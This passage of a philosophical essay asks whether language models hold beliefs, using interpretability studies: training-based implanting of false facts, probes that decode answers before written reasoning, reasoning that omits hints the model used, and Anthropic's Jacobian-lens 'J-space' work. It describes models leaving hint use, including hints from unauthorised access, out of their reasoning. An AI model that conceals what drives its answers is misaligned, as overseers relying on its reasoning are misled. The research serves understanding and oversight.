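Their main experiments used documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model. They measured belief by asking the model being tested whether something was real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. They asked the same question about real things, famous fictions and made-up names, none of which the documents mentioned. Training the assistant directly made it believe in Nexus Research, but also in much else. Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 percent after direct training and to 25 percent after grafting. The researchers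 call this loss of the distinction between real and unreal things "reality drift".

They also trained linear probes on four sets of 400 true and false statements about Spanish translations, the sizes of numbers, cities and general facts. When they trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, the average AUC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to statements such as "Nexus Research exists in the real world". Each gap in the table is the average score for real things minus the average score for made-up names, in percentage points.

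| Model | Belief in the invented company, from answers (%) | Gap in answers | Gap on probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified | 25.1 | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen, assistant trained directly | 95.1 | 31.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen, grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama, unmodified | 38.5 | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama, assistant trained directly | 94.8 | 22.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama, grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 20.7 |

On both measures, the gap is widest in the unmodified model and narrowest after direct training, but the source of the change differs. In its answers, Qwen came to treat made-up names as real. On the probes, the score for made-up names rose only from 45 to 50 percent after direct training, while the score for real things fell from 76 to 60. If the model had come to believe in the made-up names, their score should have risen more than the score for real things fell. Some of the change may also come from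 using an old probe on activations that training had altered. In the directly trained Llama, the gap on the probes shrank by more than half, yet the probes still ranked real things above unreal ones almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.84.

The size of the effect also differs between answers and probes. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, belief in the invented company rose from 12.6 percent to about 75 percent in answers, but only from 50.9 to about 60 percent on the probes. The unmodified model scored real things at 89.5 percent in answers and 69.8 percent on the probes. The implant therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the invented company and real things in answers, and about half of it on the probes.

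Nutter and colleagues also implanted false facts in Qwen, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief in them rose from about 10 to 93 with direct training and to 82 with grafting. These figures come from the model's answers. The probes tested only whether people, companies and other things exist, so the study gives no evidence of whether probe results would match the model's answers about the false facts.

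Reality drift matters for any study of implanted claims, because a model may score higher just from becoming more credulous in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a related problem in small models. A model with 3 billion parameters changed its related beliefs, as it should, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion left unrelated beliefs mostly alone but did not always change the related ones much. In the grafted Qwen, general credulity can explain only a small part of the effect, since the model gave the invented company a 98 percent chance of being real and other made-up names about 23 percent.

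### What a functionalist can conclude

The tests cover different parts of a belief's role, which matters to a functionalist. The bakery budget tests whether the claim combines with other beliefs in inference, and the smart-oven code tests whether it guides action. If a probe's reading changes along with the results of both tests, that is much better evidence of belief than the reading alone.

Even if the probe's reading agreed with the model's behaviour, the state the probe reads might not cause that behaviour, because training on documents could change the two separately. Researchers could test this by pushing the model's state for "cakes bake at 450°F" towards false while it works on the budget and checking whether the estimate falls.

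The challenge tests are harder to interpret, because a good argument should sometimes change a belief, and a belief that survives every challenge could be a sign of dogmatism. Slocum and colleagues' comparison with genuine knowledge partly addresses this problem, since a model should not give up the correct temperature under pressure either.

These states are less like beliefs in how they arise. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The warning weakened only the implants of blatantly false claims, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, or to nobody, also made little difference. People absorb claims through repetition too, but they normally give at least some weight to being told that a text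 is false. A functionalist who defines belief partly by its typical causes should count this against calling the implants beliefs.

### Acting as if a claim were true

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that training taught the model to act as if the claim were true. Training on forty thousand documents also makes sentences about 450°F ovens more probable, and a truth probe may respond to plausible text rather than to belief. Marks and Tegmark had found that pushing a model along a direction for likely text changes its "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers. In further support of this view, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false option before training predicted much of the variation in how well the implant worked, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

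In experiments, an ordinary model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions, but much worse when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on invented documents kept most of their implanted beliefs under similar instructions, so they were not pretending in the same way.

The researchers also trained models on conversations in which the prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the models no longer asserted the claim. Training a model to act as if something is true can therefore leave its ordinary answers unchanged. This result does not rule out the plausible-text explanation, because the models may have learned to assign the claim a high probability only after such a prompt.

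A stronger reply comes from an experiment that kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity, starting with paraphrases of the original description. Diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that required the model to apply the claim. If the training had only made certain sentences seem plausible, paraphrases should have worked about as well. The sceptic can still point out that diverse documents may spell out more of a claim's consequences, so some apparent inferences may only repeat what was in the documents. Researchers could test this by training a model on documents that never mention a particular consequence, such as oven wear, and then asking about it.

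The sceptic is largely right about cubic gravity, because the model uses the law in one setting and rejects it in another. The objection is weaker for the more plausible claims, because a model that applies a claim, defends it, and still asserts it when told to say what it actually believes has most of the dispositions of a believer. A functionalist needs some further difference in behaviour or processing, such as answers that change with the stakes, before calling this pretence.

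## Answers decoded before the written reasoning states them

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can wait for the answer and then search the earlier activations for signs of it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They call written reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. They describe what their probes find as the model's "internal belief".

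### Finding an answer early

Both models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues cut each reasoning text off at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice from the part before the cut.

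One method was a probe that pools the activations of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, such a probe learns a vector $q$ that determines how much weight each token's activation $h_i$ receives, and a matrix $W$ that turns the weighted average into a score for each option:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \text{scores} = W \sum_i a_i h_i$$

If $q \cdot h_i$ is 0, 0 and 3 for three tokens, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the probe's output depends almost entirely on the third token. The researchers trained the probe on opening stretches of random length, using the model's own final answer as the label.

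For forced answering, which needs no probe, the researchers ended the reasoning at the cut, wrote the opening of the answer for the model, and compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. They also showed the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and instructed it to name the option the first model was leaning towards, or reply "N/A" if the text showed no preference. They told it not to solve the question itself.

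### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order," R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe assigned one option a probability above 90 percent from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

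The performativity score compares how fast the methods improve. At each stage of the reasoning, it takes the difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves, ignoring the sign, and then averages:

$$\text{performativity} = \text{average of } |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.8 to 1.0 over the whole reasoning, and the monitor's rises steadily from 0.2 to 1.0. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the score is 0.6. A score near zero means each added step improves the accuracy of both methods about equally.

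| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Difficulty affected GPT-OSS much less, and its score on the hard questions was still about half its score on the easy ones. Its figures are also less certain, because it writes fewer steps, which makes the slopes noisier, and because a probe trained on MMLU-Redux was right only 51 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 68 percent for R1.

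The score does not detect a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 40 percentage points ahead throughout, the score would be zero, even though the text would be leaving out just as much. A constant gap does not explain R1's low score on GPQA-Diamond, because the methods also started at similar levels there.

These results don't establish that the models were putting on a show, as the word "performative" suggests. The prompt asked them to analyse each question step by step, so a model that already had an answer was still following its instructions when it wrote out the steps. The extra steps may also be a way of checking the answer, which may be wasteful if it rarely changes anything but isn't pretence. *Concise-9B* (2026) finds that about two thirds of a model's thinking comes after its answer has stopped changing when that answer is right, and 59 percent when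 it is wrong. It describes the model as checking its answer without changing it.

### What a failed probe shows

On MMLU-Redux, the pooled probe predicted R1's final answer 88.0 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, predicted it 31.9 percent of the time, close to the chance rate of about 28 percent. Boppana and colleagues think the information sits at particular tokens, so a probe reading an arbitrary token usually misses it, though the model could still retrieve it through attention. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might therefore have concluded that R1 holds no answer while it reasons.

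Activations from a single token can be enough to predict a model's answer, depending on the token. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token. The probes predicted whether two smaller models would call a tool, such as a weather service, with an AUC above 0.9. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, got similar results for yes-or-no answers on most of their tasks. The exception was logical deduction, where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most and the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

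Boppana and colleagues trained the pooled probe on random labels to check that it was not working out the answer itself, and it scored 28.2 percent. This control is weak because random labels for whole questions, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, give a probe nothing it can apply to new questions. Even a probe that could answer every question unaided would have failed to predict them. Forced answering involves no trained probe, so its early success is better evidence that the information comes from the model.

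### Changes of mind and stopping early

Visible changes of mind in the written reasoning, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation ("wait, actually"), tend to accompany real uncertainty. On 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux questions, the probe gave R1's final answer a probability of at least 90 percent throughout. Gemini found 0.020 changes of mind per step in these texts, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. If all the reasoning were for show, changes of mind should be just as common when the model is confident. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading is too strong, because confident texts still contain them about half as often as the others.

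It is less clear whether reconsiderations in the text closely follow shifts in the probe's reading. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after the probe's reading shifted by 20 percent as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent, and the pattern depended heavily on the chosen threshold and number of steps. In one case, a question about Python 3, R1 at first favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

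The probe's probabilities were well calibrated, so it could also indicate when to stop reasoning. Stopping R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95 percent saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent saved half the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. The abstract instead gives savings of up to 80 percent and 30 percent, respectively, with similar accuracy.

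### Commitment, first guess or forecast

Because the labels were the model's own final answers, the probe was trained to use anything that predicts them. The model may have already settled on option B, so that nothing it writes later will change its answer. It may have made a first guess that its reasoning usually confirms. Or it may be predicting that its text will end in "B", as it might predict the last line of a character's speech. If the model favours B from start to finish, the probe will give the same reading in all three cases.

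A model's prediction of its own output can differ from what it believes. Suppose a prompt asks the model to play a student who reasons carefully but chooses the wrong option, C. The model could represent from the start that its text will end in "C" while representing B as correct. If the probe decoded C, it would be detecting the planned output, whereas decoding B would suggest that it detects belief. Boppana and colleagues used only ordinary questions, on which a model trying to answer correctly has no reason to write an answer it doesn't believe.

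Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure preferences about output directly. Their model, Qwen3-4B, had to write several lines before giving a verdict, for instance on whether the sum of four numbers was even. At each token they computed

$$\delta = \ln \Pr(\text{yes}) - \ln \Pr(\text{no})$$

from the probabilities the model gave to the two verdicts as continuations of its text. They counted the preference as settled once $\delta$ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and never switched sides afterwards. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. The preference also settled early in eight cases where the verdict was wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that $\delta$ is "not an unrestricted semantic belief". A false belief would also lead to a wrong verdict, however, so following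 the eventual answer rather than the truth doesn't rule belief out.

Cox and colleagues offer some evidence against the forecast reading for simple judgments. In one task, a model judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and the researchers shuffled which letter stood for "plausible". They argue that their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a representation of "my answer is A". Such a concept would be a judgment about the sentence, which is closer to a belief. The argument doesn't transfer easily to R1, because no single concept of this kind could pick out the right letter across 57 subjects.

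Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models by adding a direction computed from activations recorded before the reasoning began, which changed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions about tools. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. But the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote, and Cox and colleagues did the same through the end of the answer. These experiments therefore show that the directions can affect the outcome, but not that the state before the reasoning normally determines it. Cox and colleagues also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

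*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) deleted the direction for the answer's token, which changed whether the model was right in up to 55 percent of cases. This result is also consistent with the view that the decoded answer may only predict what the model will write, since deleting that direction could make the answer harder for the model to write.

### What forced answering adds

Forced answering measures what the model would say if it had to answer immediately. The model's own layers produce the reply, so an accurate reply shows that they can use the information, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. A dispositionalist would count being ready to answer B at any point as part of believing B.

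The interruption may also create the answer it is meant to reveal. The model keeps computing after the cut and could work out an easy answer then, just as a person can say what seven times eight is without having had it in mind. In two of the smaller versions of R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interrupted model relies too heavily on whatever it is working on when it is cut off. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning after a researcher inserts the end-of-reasoning marker. Boppana and colleagues avoided this problem by reading only the next token.

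Making a model answer at several points in its reasoning can separate a first guess from a commitment, but only if a commitment is defined as an answer that lasts. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) places the commitment at the first point where the forced answer is correct, even if it changes later. With four options, a random guess would meet this standard a quarter of the time. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the choice never change again. In that study, GPT-OSS 20B had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Its forced choice of direction switched six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual choice a probability of only 0.35, so those early choices were little better than guesses.

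A probe can learn the same distinction from labels based on forced answers. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained probes to distinguish steps with no guess, a passing guess and the final guess, and the probes reliably located the final guess in several model families.

A lasting commitment to an answer may still be a decision rather than a belief. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its way. In a grid, the belief that there is a wall on the left is easy to distinguish from the decision to go left, but in a multiple-choice test, the belief that B is correct and the decision to answer B nearly always occur together.

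### Two answers in competition

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied models that had to choose between what they had learned and what a prompt claimed. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The researchers took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted each into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the activation as containing Paris. The belief dominance of an answer is the share of activations that contain it:

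$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{\text{activations that contain } b}{\text{activations examined}}$$

If 120 of 200 activations contain Paris and 30 contain New York, the two scores are 0.60 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.45 in favour of Paris. These are the median differences on factual questions, with positive numbers favouring the answer the model had learned:

| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
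|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an order to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

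An encyclopedia moved both models further than a Reddit post did, as it should if the state responds to evidence. Slocum and colleagues had found that naming a reputable source made little difference when they implanted claims through training. But the two orders differed in effect even more than the two sources did. An order to defer to the user is no evidence about France, so it should not change a belief about France's capital, and a state that shifts with such an order looks more like acceptance than belief.

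The sign of the difference predicted the model's final answer in 90 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning. The measure averages over the whole reasoning, so it cannot show when the model decided and is not early prediction like that of Boppana and colleagues.

The researchers also added activations containing the losing answer while the model reasoned. This changed the final answer in 28 percent of cases, compared with about 5 percent for random noise. When they forced the model to reproduce its original text, so that only the activations differed, 19 percent of answers still changed. The activations can therefore influence the answer without first changing the written reasoning.

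However, the measure captures less than the word "belief" suggests. An activation decoded as "New York" contains a concept, not the proposition that New York is the capital of France. The measure would also count "not New York", though such negations were rare. In 64 percent of the cases where models rejected the false claim, the false answer was still strongly present during the reasoning. A model may need to represent a claim to reject it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this, and define a belief as whatever guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true.

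## Representations that shape an answer but go unreported

Probes can often decode a model's answer before its written reasoning states it. That reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and an answer placed in the question's metadata. The researchers asked every question with and without its hint, picked out the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint.

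When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The rates fell to 20 and 29 percent when using the hint would have been improper, for instance because the answer came from unauthorised access. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

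In these results, the models' reasoning left out the hint's effect on the answer. This doesn't show that the models were unable to report the hint. It was plain text in the prompt, and a model could presumably have repeated it on request. Similarly, a juror may remember a newspaper headline but never mention that it swayed her vote.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built a substitute for part of the model from features they could label, tracked how those features affected one another, and tested their account by suppressing features in the original model.

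Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so Haiku answers 95. Neither route carries a 1. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

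The researchers think Haiku learned to add through whatever circuits gave correct sums, and separately learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote.

They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does, so Haiku may also reach 95 in other ways. But it would be surprising if the missing part were the schoolbook method.

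Wrongly explaining how you reached a result doesn't count against your believing it. People are poor at explaining how they recognise a face, but they still believe that the person in front of them is their sister. It is harder to say whether Haiku ever believes the intermediate steps, such as that the sum is near 92.

### Stich's subdoxastic states

Stephen Stich named such intermediate steps in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978). A subdoxastic state carries information and helps produce beliefs, but is not a belief. His examples include the rules of grammar that linguists attribute to ordinary speakers. An English speaker hears at once that "the boys is late" is wrong, and many linguists think this judgment depends on rules stored in the speaker's mind, most of which the speaker could not state.

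Stich gives two reasons for denying that these states are beliefs. First, adults can normally say what they believe when asked, but speakers can't state the stored rules of grammar. Second, a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield a conclusion, whereas a stored rule of grammar affects little besides how a person understands and produces sentences.

He illustrates the second point with someone who believes that if a certain rule belongs to her grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if her brain does use this rule, she will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because her reasoning does not combine the stored rule with her belief about him. If she read about the rule in a textbook and came to believe that it belongs to her grammar, she would draw the conclusion immediately.

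The point about inference is stronger for a functionalist, because combining with other states is part of what defines a belief. It is more doubtful that a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. A man may be unable to admit, even to himself, that his business is failing, yet stop making long-term plans, hide the accounts from his wife and apply for jobs. This thought combines with his other beliefs and desires in the usual ways, so it seems right to call it a belief.

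By these standards, Haiku's estimate of 92 looks subdoxastic, because it contributes to the answer but Haiku's explanation leaves it out. It would look more like a belief if the same state also guided other decisions, such as whether a coach with 80 seats could carry two groups of 36 and 59 people.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, presents a method that bears on both of Stich's reasons. The researchers looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, then tested whether it also reasons with them, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes work mostly in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can use. The researchers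 take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is based on small nudges. If one number in an activation rises slightly, the final layer's activations change slightly too, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. The researchers computed it at many positions in a thousand texts and took the average:

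$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table and then convert the result into word probabilities, as the model does with its final activation:

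$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The function norm rescales the numbers, the matrix $W_U$ turns them into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token $w$ therefore has its own direction $v_w$ at each layer, and its score depends on $v_w \cdot h_\ell$. If the direction for "spider" is (2, 1), the direction for "ant" is (1, 2) and the activation is (3, −1), then "spider" scores 5 and "ant" scores 1.

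Averaging over many texts is essential because, in a single text, a nudge might make "spider" more likely for some accidental reason. Averaging gives more weight to directions that would lead the model to mention spiders in many different contexts, whether or not it is about to do so now. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. The restriction to a few matters because a model has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so with enough word directions one could rebuild almost any activation. The researchers usually allow at most 25, each with a weight of zero or more:

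$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le 25$$

The combination closest to an activation is its J-space component. Whatever is left over is the remainder.

### Swapping one concept for another

In one experiment, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, and Claude answered "Rugby". If the two directions are perpendicular, such a swap turns 5 units along "Soccer" and 1 along "Rugby" into 1 and 5, and changes nothing else in the activation.

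The lens chooses directions for their effect on words, so swapping them would be expected to change Claude's answers. For a fairer test, the researchers found concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded Claude's activations just before it answered requests like "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component typically held only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance. The researchers split each vector into this component and the remainder, rescaled both to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

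The researchers rescaled the component and the remainder to equal size before comparing their effects. A component with 6 or 7 percent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so this enlarged it considerably relative to the remainder. The figures therefore show how effective each part is at equal size, rather than how much each contributes in ordinary use.

The remainder's 5 percent effect might have been direct, or later layers might have used the remainder to restore the word directions. To find out which, the researchers repeated the swap of the remainder while clamping the relevant word directions, which means holding them at their normal values in every layer and position. The effect fell to zero, so the remainder affected the naming of the item only through the J-space.

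The J-space also contains steps in the model's reasoning that never appear in its output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that Claude first identified the animal and then worked out the number, and that the swap didn't work simply because the direction for "ant" contains some "6".

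In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order. Each number is the result of a complete step, whereas Haiku's estimate was an intermediate value within a single addition.

### Reasoning with the J-space suppressed

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

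This is good evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning, but not that its contents combine with other information, as beliefs do. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network in which one module stores who is holding a football and another stores where everyone is. When the network is asked where the football is, the first module might send the holder's name, and the second would look up that person's location. Or the first might already have the location and send that, and the second would only pass it on. Cutting the connection between the modules ruins the answer in both cases.

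He and Wu solve this by transplanting a message from a different situation. Suppose the network is asked where the ball is. In the original situation, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other situation, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. If the transplanted message contains a location, the network will answer "kitchen". If it contains Bill's name, the second module will look up Bill's location in the original situation and answer "hospital". In small networks that He and Wu built with modules that communicate only through a shared workspace, the answer was the equivalent of "hospital" 97 percent of the time. Other networks merely passed on the answer, and one of these differed only in its training data from a network that didn't.

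The closest equivalent for Claude is in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which replaced "France" with "China" inside the model. The same swap changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. One finished answer could not fit all four questions, so other parts of the model must be using "China" to find different facts. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words.

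### Using the past tense without naming it

Information can also guide Claude without entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read the same passage after one of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which had to be in the past tense, and the other asked when the events took place. Claude's predictions respected the tense under both questions, but "past" appeared in the lens as Claude read the passage only when the question asked about timing. A similar test with parts of speech gave the same result. Claude supplied an adjective where the sentence needed one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech.

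Another experiment tested whether the difference affects what Claude can do with the information. Claude read text broken into lines of equal width, about 46 characters in one example, then continued it, breaking its own lines at about the right place. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the spelled-out length, the swap changed Claude's answer from "F" to "S", although Claude never wrote the number.

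In these experiments, Stich's two marks of belief occur together. Claude does not report the length that controls the line breaks, and the swap does not affect that length. Once the length is in the J-space, Claude can report it and combine it with its knowledge of spelling.

A word can appear in the J-space without Claude using it for the task at hand. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whenever Claude read a Spanish passage. When researchers replaced it with "French", Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude therefore had separate states guiding its writing and its statements about the language.

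### Whether this division marks belief

The tense example gives less support than it seems to for the view that the contents of the J-space are Claude's beliefs and everything else is mere processing. Claude can bring the tense into the J-space as soon as a question calls for it, whereas speakers can't uncover their rules of grammar however often they are asked. Claude is more like a reader absorbed in a novel who has not thought about its tense but would say "past" without hesitation if asked. Many philosophers would say the reader has a dispositional belief about the tense.

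It is less clear whether Claude has a belief about the length of the lines. A person who has never counted the characters in a line has no belief about the number, even if she could count them. Claude resembles her if it works out the number afresh when asked, and resembles the novel reader if it reads the length from the state that already controls its line breaks. Researchers could test this by altering that state and checking whether the reported number changes. If it did, there would be a case for saying that Claude had the belief before anyone asked.

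The J-space also contains things that Claude doesn't believe. When the researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, along with words like "imagine" and "thinking". Telling Claude to ignore a concept also made the concept appear, though less often than telling Claude to think about it. A person can likewise think of an orange without believing anything about it. So the J-space more plausibly shows what Claude is actively considering than what it believes. That would include Claude's current judgments, but also its suppositions, plans and distractions.

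In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, liken Haiku's false account of addition to choice blindness. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Many then explained why they had "chosen" it. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space gives Claude similarly limited access to its own processing, but say the evidence is still thin.

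### Words without sentences

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that the two words belong together. A concept with no short name may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, addresses this limitation, and Gurnee and colleagues also propose some extensions.

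The lack of structure is a more serious problem for a theory of belief. The lens produces an unordered list of words, and such a list doesn't determine a proposition, as Chalmers pointed out about sparse autoencoders. The words "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" don't show who treated whom. Similarly, the researchers found "fake" in the J-space during some safety tests, but that doesn't show what the model took to be fake.

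The structure could be missing from the J-space itself or only from the list. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on one Qwen model and two versions of Google's Gemma 3. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in who did what to whom, and varied the word order and grammar so that a word's position would not reveal its role. Linear probes on the full activations identified the roles almost perfectly, but the same kind of probe on the J-space component was close to chance. Probes did better on a random part of the activation with the same number of dimensions, so the J-space seems to leave out this information in particular.

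The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions. Of the three models, only the larger Gemma became specifically worse at telling who did what. The other two could apparently still answer questions such as "Who treated someone?" using information outside the J-space.

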